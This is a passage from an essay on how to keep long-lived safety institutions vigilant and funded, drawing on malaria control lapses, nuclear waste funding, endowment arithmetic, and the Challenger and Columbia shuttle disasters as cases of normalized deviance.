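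It is safer to require an outside review and a vote every ten years, but let the institution continue if the legislature does nothing. Its technical rules could expire only once replacements are in force. Legislators could ignore the review, so this puts less pressure on a complacent institution than a true sunset clause. That seems an acceptable drawback for a hazard where a lapse could kill people.

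### One overseer or several

The simplest reason to have several bodies is to separate conflicting jobs. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan left the two jobs in one ministry for almost four more decades.

Having several regulators also helps when one hesitates. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, European regulators on March 12, and the FAA on March 13. The foreign regulators could act alone because they had their own legal powers, much as other Italian ports could suspend trade with Venice. But before the crashes, they had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the design, and none had caught the flaw. Japan's two nuclear bodies were even less useful as a check on each other because both depended on the utilities.

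Several overseers cost more than one, may give firms conflicting instructions, and can each assume that another is handling a problem. A charter that creates several should give each its own experts and access to the evidence, have different authorities appoint their leaders, and name the overseer responsible for each danger. Any of them should be able to order a temporary halt without the others' consent.

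### Long terms or rotation

Long, fixed terms give leaders time to learn the job and make them less afraid of the government that appointed them. Staggering the terms limits how many leaders any one government can appoint. On a board of seven whose members serve single, staggered 14-year terms, one seat opens every two years. Unless members leave early, a government can fill only two seats in four years and needs eight years to appoint a majority.

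But those terms work only if the government respects them. The law lets the president remove a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson about four years early without citing any of these grounds. A charter can let a dismissed member challenge the decision in court and stay in office until the court rules, but that helps only while governments obey courts.

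Long terms also keep a bad appointee in place, and inspectors who spend decades with the same firm may become its friends. Moving inspectors around breaks up those friendships, but Japan's ministry did it so often that its inspectors never became experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better compromise. Its resident inspectors at each power plant must generally move to a different plant after seven years, so they keep their skills but no longer inspect people they know.

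The hope of a well-paid job in the industry is harder to deal with. A charter can make staff wait several years before joining a firm they have overseen, but fewer experts will want to work for the institution under that rule. If a few companies employ most of the people who understand the technology, as with advanced AI, the institution may have to pay far more than a normal government salary to hire the experts it needs.

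## Securing money that survives success

A charter can give an institution strong powers and independent leaders, but the institution still needs funding every year. That funding is often most at risk after a run of good years, as it was for New York's tuberculosis program. There are dozens of similar cases in malaria control, enough to examine how often a lack of money causes a lapse and what the other causes are.

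### When malaria control weakens

Malaria is a parasitic disease that mosquitoes carry from person to person. Control programs spray insecticide on the inside walls of houses, hand out treated bed nets, and find and treat patients. These measures reduce malaria but usually leave the climate, the housing and the local mosquitoes much as they were. When they stop, malaria tends to rise back towards its old level.

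In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues searched medical databases and World Health Organization (WHO) records for reports of malaria rising again where control had earlier reduced it. They counted only rises that lasted more than a single year or season. They screened 927 records and kept 208 reports, which described 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. The reports attributed 68 of the 75 resurgences (91 percent) at least partly to a weakened control program, 44 to conditions that helped the disease spread, such as migration or new irrigation, and 24 to resistance to drugs or insecticides.

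Programs most often weakened because they were short of money. The review's abstract gives this reason for 39 of the 68 cases, and its main text for 37. The lower count is safer because the text also gives it as 49 percent of all 75 resurgences. Complacency and poor execution came close behind, with 32 cases. Many programs had both problems.

Only 45 of the 273 causes suggested in the reports came with any in-depth analysis. Of those 45, 27 (60 percent) pointed to a weakened program, a much smaller majority than 91 percent suggests. The people writing the reports also had their own interests. Program staff may prefer to blame resistant mosquitoes rather than their own mistakes, and staff who need donors have a reason to blame a lack of donations.

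A finance minister also can't use the review to judge how risky a cut is. It covers only places where malaria did return, as Yukich and Chitnis (2017) point out in *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination*. Some countries relaxed their controls and stayed free of the disease. Of 50 programs that had eliminated malaria, Cohen and colleagues found later resurgences in only four.

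Yukich and Chitnis simulated what happens when a program stops replacing bed nets, following a population of 10,000 for 20 years. Malaria was likely to return in most settings. The risk was lower where transmission had been low before the program began, malaria had been eliminated or nearly eliminated, and clinics kept finding and treating cases. So cutting funding can be reasonable if the underlying danger has shrunk, but if the program is only holding the danger down, the same cut will probably bring it back. Case counts look equally good in both situations.

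### India, Swaziland and Mauritius

In the late 1950s the US government began supplying India with DDT, a cheap insecticide. India's malaria cases fell from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. When the American commitment ended, India could not buy or make enough DDT, and in 1965–66 it was more than 30 percent short. By 1976 it had more than six million cases a year.

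The shortage of money was not the only cause. *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India* also blames insecticide resistance and the growth of cities, which the original program had left out. Cohen and colleagues treat resistance as secondary, because DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were effective. But those alternatives generally cost more, so resistance made the shortage worse.

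By the 1950s, malaria in Swaziland (now Eswatini) had fallen so far that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. The WHO-funded malaria program lost much of its budget, and its staff fell from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s. Epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In Thailand, foreign governments phased out their aid in 1970, after the share of blood samples containing the malaria parasite had dropped to 1.7 percent. The share rose to 8 percent within six years.

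Swaziland later lost outside support again, with much less damage. After a malaria program it shared with its neighbors closed, cases rose from 626 in 2012 to 962 in 2013, according to *Sustaining control*. This time the country had kept its own program, which stepped up its work, and cases fell to 711 the next year.

Mauritius let its malaria surveillance lapse even though it had not lost a donor. It ended local transmission in 1969, and WHO certified it as malaria-free in 1973. *Preventing the Reintroduction of Malaria in Mauritius* (Tatarsky, Aboobakar and colleagues, 2011) reports that the search for new cases then slackened. The government had already merged the malaria unit into the general health service, and the program had about half the surveillance and laboratory staff it needed. By 1975 health workers were unwilling to test routinely for malaria. Blood samples took nine days to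 reach the laboratory, although newspapers from the capital reached the whole island within three hours.

In 1975 a cyclone created pools where mosquitoes could breed, and laborers came from India, where malaria was common, to help rebuild. An outbreak of 41 cases grew to 668, and malaria stayed for 23 years.

Cohen and colleagues class this as laxness and report no shortage of money. *The central role of national programme management* (Smith Gueye, Newby and colleagues, 2016) likewise describes government funding of the program as consistent. More money might have filled the empty posts, but it would not by itself have made health workers test their patients.

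Mauritius has had no local transmission of malaria since 1998. Stopping transmission cut its malaria spending by about half, from an average of $4.43 per person a year during the 1982 to 1988 campaign to $2.06 in 2008. The remaining spending has to continue for as long as travelers bring the parasite in. About a third of it goes on tracing and testing passengers from malarial countries. Tatarsky and colleagues estimate that this screening lowers the yearly risk of local transmission by roughly two percentage points. That may be worth the money, but the screening budget is easy to cut in a year without an outbreak.

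### A late agreement on Bioko Island

A program on Bioko Island, part of Equatorial Guinea, had reduced malaria over 20 years, mainly by spraying houses. In 2024 negotiations with its funders ran late, and most prevention stopped until the two sides reached an agreement in July. Spraying resumed only in late September, with too little insecticide to cover the whole island. Clinics diagnosed and treated patients throughout.

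*Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island* (Galick, Hergott and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect. Health facilities confirmed 15,121 cases in 2024, 41 percent more than the average for the previous three years. In the annual household survey, the share of people carrying the main malaria parasite rose from 12.9 to 15.9 percent, about where it had been a decade earlier. The researchers estimate that uninterrupted control would have prevented a quarter of the year's cases (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 36 percent). Cases fell quickly once spraying resumed, and by the end of the year they were close to the level expected without an interruption.

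The estimate assumes that earlier trends would otherwise have continued, since there was no comparison island. A new public hospital also opened in January 2024 and may have recorded cases that would previously have gone uncounted. But cases at that hospital also fell after the spraying, which would be odd if better recording explained the rise. The increase in infections was statistically clear only in the capital's district, where most islanders live.

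Bioko recovered within months because its clinics and survey teams were still working and the funders came back. It had lacked only cash during a slow negotiation, which a reserve could have supplied.

### The American aid cuts of 2025

A much larger interruption began in early 2025, when the Trump administration canceled most of the programs run by USAID, the US foreign aid agency. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* identified 157 US health awards that included malaria work. The government terminated 80 percent of them.

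The damage is easiest to see where American money paid for a service that nobody else took over. In northern Cameroon, the United States had paid more than 2,000 community health workers to reach remote villages and had supplied artesunate, an injected drug for severe malaria. Reuters journalists found that one clinic had run out of the drug, and local officials blamed the cuts for a rise in deaths (Daily Dispatch, 2025). In northern Zambia, a researcher told CIDRAP that spraying had worked well but there was no money to continue it (*'We are worried': Malaria mounts a comeback after slashed US funding*).

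Zimbabwe's figures are the most alarming. The country had about 17,000 malaria cases and 34 deaths between January and April 2024, before the cuts. Save the Children's *Aid Cuts Threaten Zimbabwe's Malaria Gains, With Cases and Deaths Surging* (2026) reports more than 65,000 cases and 174 deaths between January and mid-April 2026. Save the Children was a partner in the canceled work and has an interest in restoring it. Malaria also varies with the weather, and allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) lists both climate change and funding cuts as threats to the region's progress.

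Malaria fell in other countries. Burkina Faso's cases dropped by 32 percent and its deaths by 44 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Malawi's cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that the head of the national program credits bed nets handed out in 2024 and 2025. Nets last several years, so a country that has just received them has some protection against a funding cut, and the harm may appear only when the nets wear out.

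Other funders also filled part of the gap. The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, helped countries distribute 196 million nets in 2025, up from 162 million the year before. Its director, Peter Sands, said some countries had come through with remarkably little impact and others had fared much worse (Cullinan, 2026, *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria*).

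It is too early to give a worldwide toll from the cuts. KFF's *The President's Malaria Initiative and Other U.S. Government Global Malaria Efforts* gives global estimates of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths, but these are for 2024, the year before the cuts. Forecasts of deaths from defunding, like those in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, come from models.

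The cuts also exposed how few independent funders there were. In the 2024 financial year the United States provided 33 percent of the Global Fund's budget and 20 percent of WHO's, according to *African leaders and regional institutions*. If a health ministry relied on USAID, the Global Fund and WHO, a single government could reduce the money it received from all three.

### Yearly budgets and dedicated taxes

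Most safety institutions depend on appropriations, the money a legislature votes for them each year. This keeps them answerable to elected officials, and their budgets can grow as fast as the danger does. But legislators have to keep paying to prevent a harm they no longer see. An unrelated dispute can also interrupt funding. In the autumn of 2025, many US agencies went 43 days without appropriations while Congress argued, mainly about health insurance subsidies.

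Legislators sometimes keep funding protection against a danger people no longer see. Cohen and colleagues cite childhood vaccination, which many governments still fund in full although few parents have ever seen measles or diphtheria. They suggest treating malaria control as a similar routine service, with a long-term budget that doesn't depend on current case numbers. A legislature can help by approving money for five years at a time, so that one bad year doesn't interrupt the work.

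A dedicated tax, like the one that supports the Dutch water boards, avoids the yearly argument over funding but can expire or shrink. In 1980 the United States began taxing oil and chemical companies to help pay for Superfund, its program for cleaning up abandoned toxic sites. Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995, and by 2003 the program had spent the money they raised. It then relied mostly on general revenue until Congress restored the taxes in 2021 and 2022.

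Inflation can do similar damage without any vote. The federal gasoline tax, which pays for roads, has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, while consumer prices have more than doubled. A founder should therefore link a dedicated tax to the cost of the work and have the tax continue until the legislature repeals it.

### Fees on the industry, and the Nuclear Waste Fund

A safety institution can charge the industry it regulates, so that those who create the danger pay for overseeing it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. This income rises and falls with the size of the industry, which may not match the size of the danger. A closed reactor earns no money even though its spent fuel still needs guarding.

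Fees can also make an overseer afraid of losing the firms that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US banking regulator, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and a bank could switch to another regulator by changing its charter. One bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. Examiners repeatedly found serious problems with its lending, but the office did little to make the bank fix them. In 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history, and two years later Congress voted to abolish the office. The law should assign each firm an overseer and require the firm to pay it, so that firms cannot take their fees elsewhere.

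Even a reliable fee may never achieve its purpose, as happened with the US Nuclear Waste Fund. Under a 1982 law, nuclear utilities paid the Department of Energy a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold, which came to about $750 million a year. In return, the department promised to start taking their spent fuel by January 31, 1998.

The law let the department spend this money only when Congress appropriated it. Under federal budget rules, the fees reduced the reported deficit whether or not anyone spent them, while spending on a repository had to compete with other programs under annual limits. Congress therefore had a reason to leave the money in the fund.

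The department spent years studying a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration moved to abandon it in 2010, and Congress soon stopped paying for the project, but the utilities still had to pay the fee. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the department to stop charging it because the department had not shown that the fee matched the likely cost of disposal. Its forecast of the fund's final balance ranged from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus.

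The government stopped collecting fees for the fund in May 2014. The fund holds more than $40 billion, but most of the spent fuel is still at the power plants, and taxpayers have paid the utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government failed to remove it as promised. The fund's balance consists of Treasury securities, which the government owes to itself, so the government would have to tax or borrow to spend the money.

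Sweden's nuclear companies also pay into a waste fund, but that fund reimburses disposal work without waiting for a yearly vote in parliament. Construction of the Swedish repository began in January 2025. Local support also differed, since Nevada fought its repository and the Swedish municipality accepted one. Still, a founder who earmarks money has to protect the spending as well as the income.

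### What an endowment would cost

An endowment is money that an institution invests to fund itself from the returns. The institution then doesn't have to rely on yearly budget votes or on the firms it oversees for money, but it needs a very large sum at the start.

Suppose an institution costs 100 million a year and its investments earn 3 percent a year after inflation. If its costs rise only with inflation, it needs an endowment of about 3.3 billion (100 million / 0.03). If its costs grow 1 percent a year faster than inflation, the endowment must do the same, which leaves only 2 percent to spend each year and raises the endowment needed to 5 billion. If costs grow 2 percent faster than inflation, it needs 10 billion. In general, the endowment must be *C* / (*r* − *g*), where *C* is the first-year cost, *r* is the real return and *g* is the real growth in costs.

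| Real growth in costs | Endowment needed | Yearly cost after 200 years, in today's money | How long 3.3 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 billion | 100 million | Indefinitely |
| 1% a year | 5 billion | 730 million | 56 years |
| 2% a year | 10 billion | 5.2 billion | 42 years |
| 3% a year | No sum is enough | 37 billion | 34 years |

A founder who wrongly assumes flat costs would leave an institution that runs out of money within two or three work generations. The assumption is a poor one because most of the cost of watching for danger is salaries, which tend to rise faster than prices over the long run. In Mauritius, salaries made up 90 percent of malaria spending in 2008.

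No endowment can last forever if the costs it covers grow at least as fast as its returns. AI oversight may face this problem for some time, because it has more systems to test every year and competes with AI companies for staff and computing power. Government AI institutes mostly depend on appropriations rather than endowments.

Real returns also vary. If the 3.3 billion fund lost 30 percent of its value in the first year and then earned a steady 3 percent, it would have to cut its spending to 70 million a year or run out of money in about 41 years. A sensible founder would start with more than the formula requires and make spending fall automatically after a large loss.

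A perpetual income can last for centuries and still lose nearly all its value. In 1648 a Dutch water board sold a bond for 1,000 guilders that promised interest forever. The board's successor still pays, but the interest is now about €11 a year because the amount never rose with prices. Governments can also seize endowments. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took land that donors had meant them to keep forever.

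### Combining the sources

Since each kind of income fails for different reasons, a founder can match it to work that can tolerate that kind of failure.

| Source of money | What its income follows | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Political attention | Emergencies and new tasks |
| Dedicated tax | The tax base and the legislated rate | Long-term physical works, such as dikes |
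| Fees on the industry | The size of the industry | Licensing and routine inspection |
| Endowment | Investment returns | A small permanent team that watches for danger |

Endowing only the small team is much cheaper than endowing the whole institution. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million pays for the people who would notice a threat and warn the public. An endowment of 1 billion would support them if their costs grew 1 percent a year, and 2 billion would support them if costs grew 2 percent. This team couldn't run a full program, but it could still report that the program had lapsed and train others once the money returned.

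A reserve equal to one year's budget costs just 100 million and would cover a delay like Bioko's. If each year had a 5 percent chance of bringing no money, an institution without a reserve would expect ten unfunded years over 200 years. With a one-year reserve that it refilled as soon as funding resumed, it would run out only when two bad years came in a row, and would expect about half an unfunded year over the same period.

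Budget cuts tend to persist. New York's tuberculosis program was underfunded for more than a decade, and a one-year reserve would have done little for it. Legislators may also see an untouched reserve as spare money and take it, so the charter should specify who may draw on it and when.

One drawback of secure money is that an institution that never has to ask for its budget seldom has to explain how it spends it. The charter could require the institution to publish a few measures of its work every year. In Mauritius in 1974, useful measures would have been how many laboratory posts were filled and how many days a blood sample took to arrive.

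## Stopping exceptions from becoming the standard

An institution with secure funding and independent leaders can still become less vigilant if its staff get used to breaking their own rules. Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had known for more than eight years about the flaw that destroyed it.

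### The O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work.

NASA's 1977 rules required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe," meaning the crew would still get home if one part failed. The second O-ring was there for that reason. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

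In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case by filling it with water at one and a half times its firing pressure. The designers had calculated that the joint would close, but it opened slightly, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." He drafted one memo in 1978 and another in 1979 for his branch chief to sign, and the commission found no reply to either. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a backup seal, even though engineers could not verify that the second ring would work once the pressure passed 40 percent of its maximum.

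On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 1.3 millimeters of an O-ring about 7 millimeters thick. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted Ray's argument and reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule and needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed in March 1983, less than a week before a launch. Managers still assumed that the second ring would nearly always work.

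The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged rings in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by 2.3 millimeters at most, and a ring with a 2.4-millimeter cut had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA approved the next flight on that margin of about 5 percent, knowing it might erode the rings again.

The safety checks were adding to the damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with compressed air, and NASA had raised the pressure to make the test more reliable. The higher pressure made holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas later shot through the holes. The share of flights with damage in the joints around the nozzle rose from 12 percent to 56 and then to 88 as the test pressure increased. Engineers knew about this side effect and accepted it to be sure the rings were sealing.

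In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments and left jet-black soot behind the ring. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable." In an 18-page briefing, its engineers named cold as a likely factor, but NASA's top-level review received a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

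A flight that April was worse. When Thiokol took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints in June, engineers found that the first ring had never sealed. Gas had eaten away 4.3 millimeters of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until engineers had fixed the problem or could show that it wouldn't recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

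In December a director at Marshall wanted old problems cleared from the tracking system, and Thiokol asked NASA to close this one. When the commission asked Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed closing an unfixed problem, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed five days before *Challenger*'s launch, a decision Mulloy later called an error. The constraint therefore did not come up in the final reviews.

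### The night before the launch

The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back as the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained it after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone against launching below 53°F.

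George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

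Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready. Lund later told the commission that the opposite was true that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove this, because no joint had yet failed completely.

They had stronger evidence than they presented. When managers looked for an effect of temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The pattern is easier to find after the disaster, when people know where to look, but the data were available beforehand.

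The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving each round makes the next seem safer. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the program would still have had a 38 percent chance of completing the first 24 without one.

### Mistake or misconduct?

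Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly risked lives, but she changed her mind after reading the archives, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, points out that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves recommended accepting the O-ring risk on earlier flights. Each time, the team found something unexpected, analyzed it and reclassified it as acceptable. She considers the first acceptance critical because it set the precedent for every later decision.

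The warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. Several clean flights might follow a damaged one. The cold launch of January 1985 seemed like a freak event. When erosion began to appear on every flight later that year, the engineers took it as a sign that they understood the joint. The team also couldn't easily stop flights to investigate a problem it had judged tolerable from its own numbers, because NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by flying often.

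Most of the bad decisions passed through the proper meetings and carried the proper signatures, so an auditor who checked only whether staff had followed procedure would have missed most of what went wrong. Vaughan goes a little too far in arguing that the managers conformed to NASA's launch rules throughout, since the commission found that Marshall should have reported the launch constraint to the next level of management and did not.

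### *Columbia*, 17 years later

NASA stopped flying for more than two and a half years, redesigned the joint and created a new safety office, and no O-ring destroyed another shuttle. But insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hitting the spacecraft, although the original design rules allowed no such debris. Investigators later found foam loss on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable images. As crews kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters. Managers assigned someone to study it but launched the next shuttle before the study was due.

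On January 16, 2003, foam hit the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia*. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers turned them down. Once again, the people who were worried had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and *Columbia* broke apart with seven people aboard.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had "tolerated foam problems without sufficient engineering justification" and that its safety staff had stayed silent. The board wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam" (quoted in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*). At a lunch after the report came out, a woman from NASA burst into tears in front of Vaughan and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

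The *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters were 17 years apart, less than one working generation. NASA learned from *Challenger* to distrust O-rings, but it continued to accept other anomalies because nothing had gone wrong yet. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board investigating *Columbia* had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

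The US Navy's response to a disaster has protected its submarines for much longer. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a certification program called SUBSAFE. In the preceding 48 years, it had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. In the 63 years since, it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine at sea. (The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not fully certified.) Better submarines and navigation explain some of the improvement, but the Navy had also responded to the sinking with a permanent requirement that builders and shipyards had to meet before a submarine could dive.

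### Rasmussen's model of drift

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how an organization could drift into danger without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Staff can do their work in many ways, but they have to stay within three limits. If the work costs too much, the organization goes broke. If it takes too much effort, people can't keep it up. If it becomes too careless, there is an accident. Managers push to cut costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety limit.

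Staff feel the limits on cost and effort every day, but may discover the safety limit only by crossing it. Backups make the safety limit harder to see, because someone can neglect one safeguard without visible effect while the others still work. Rasmussen's example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. People in different departments had made decisions about the ship's design, loading and schedule that seemed sensible within their own work, but none of them could see how the decisions would combine.

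Suppose an inspection takes 60 minutes, and each year the staff shorten it by 5 percent. They never cut more than three minutes in a year, but after 20 years, or one working generation, the inspection takes about 22 minutes and most of the staff have never seen the full version.

Safety campaigns move work back from the safety limit for a while, but the pressures to cut cost and effort return when the campaign ends. Rasmussen preferred to show people how close they were to the limit so they could learn to work near it. His model is qualitative, so an inspector can't use it to calculate how fast an organization is drifting or how much margin is left.

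### A review of 33 studies

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and kept 33 papers on high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare and nine about energy, chemicals and other process industries. The rest covered rail, aviation, firefighting and food processing, or no particular industry.

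The papers describe many small breaches. Some clinicians disconnected a patient's monitors before the anesthetic had worn off, to get the operating room ready sooner. On some rail journeys, drivers saw so many caution signals that the signals lost their meaning. New safeguards sometimes made people feel protected, so they took more risks.

Sedlar and colleagues grouped the causes under seven headings, including pressure to produce, leadership, poorly designed procedures and the absence of bad consequences. Pressure to produce came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Only three of the 14 discussed people getting used to the risk itself, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

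This is fairly weak evidence about causes. Twenty-one of the papers relied on secondary data, and only one person coded the material. Many of the studies worked backward from an accident or a malpractice claim, so they can't show how often people bend the same rules without harm. The review included only papers that already used the concept, so it was bound to find the pattern in every industry it covered. This weakens Barkett and colleagues' inference that the pattern comes from the structure of organizations under competitive pressure. The review also offers no tested remedy.

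Experiments support one part of the theory. In 2008 the business researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people whether they would drive an imaginary Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through similar storms were more willing to drive on, even though the stated odds of damage were the same. Sedlar and colleagues also cite a study of shuttle records, which found that reported anomalies fell over time before each disaster. The researchers thought NASA staff had probably stopped reporting familiar problems rather than solved them.

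### Can an organization stay reliable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in 1979. A valve stuck open, an indicator misled the operators, and they cut back the cooling water the reactor needed. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems where parts can interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

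Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested this view on American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a military base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, on the fence and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

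La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, all at Berkeley, studied organizations with few accidents and reached more hopeful conclusions. On aircraft carriers, they found constant training, overlapping checks, and junior sailors who could halt a landing if they saw a problem. The psychologist Karl Weick, who joined this line of research, told of a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck. Officers sent the airborne aircraft to land elsewhere, the crew searched the deck, and the next day the officers publicly praised the sailor.

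Perrow and Sagan replied that carriers are unusually favorable places. Their crews are disciplined, well funded and cut off from most outside pressures, and they practice the same dangerous task many times a day. La Porte and Rochlin answered that they had never claimed an organization could be free of accidents. They also objected that Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since an accident confirms it and a long safe record can be taken to mean only that the accident hasn't happened yet.

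The best examples on both sides have problems. In 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio and confused the operators in the same way. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. This fits the sociologist Barry Turner's view that warning signs almost always precede a disaster and that people can act on them. Sedlar and colleagues contrast this view with Perrow's. Perrow didn't class *Challenger* as a normal accident, because NASA had ignored clear warnings.

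The Berkeley group had also studied American air traffic control as a success. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, DC, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close to each other there 85 times in about three years. Controllers and pilots had tolerated the danger much as NASA had tolerated foam strikes. Even so, the system had handled millions of flights a year for more than two decades without a comparable collision involving an American airliner.

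The disagreement is partly about timescale. The Berkeley group showed that good practices can make accidents rare for years, and Perrow argues that rare accidents still happen if an organization runs long enough. Both points matter to a designer planning for centuries. The carrier practices also depend on constant feedback, so they probably suit routine inspections better than watching for a threat that arrives once in a lifetime.

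### Procedures that could stop the drift

The O-ring limit moved because the same people measured the damage, set the limit and decided whether to fly. A safety institution can write down its limits before it has any results to explain away, and require a signed waiver for each breach. The waiver should give the reason, the size of the breach and an expiry date. Reviewers should compare each request with the original limit, because ten successive increases of 10 percent would multiply the limit by 2.6.

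Airlines already put time limits on exceptions. An American airliner may fly with certain equipment broken, but many of these permissions expire after 3, 10 or 120 days. Airlines are very safe, though nobody seems to have measured how much the deadlines contribute. An expiry date is useless if renewal is automatic. The manager who imposed the launch constraint on the shuttle also decided whether to waive it, and he did so six times in a row. Someone else should decide on renewals, and the charter should limit how many are allowed.

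The evidence is better for requiring people to prove that something is safe before they proceed. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. American law required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept rejecting the maker's evidence as inadequate, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. The country had far fewer cases, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors. But the same rule also delays useful drugs.

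Proving safety can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, but an official review in 2009 found that they had assumed from the start that it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Whoever judges the proof must therefore be willing to reject it and should not treat a clean record as enough.

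Someone outside the chain of people responsible for output should be able to stop the work. Thiokol had a veto in practice, since Hardy said he would not launch against its advice, but it depended on NASA for its contract. SUBSAFE separates the managers responsible for cost and schedule from the engineers who judge whether a submarine is safe, and its record is the best long-run evidence for this separation.

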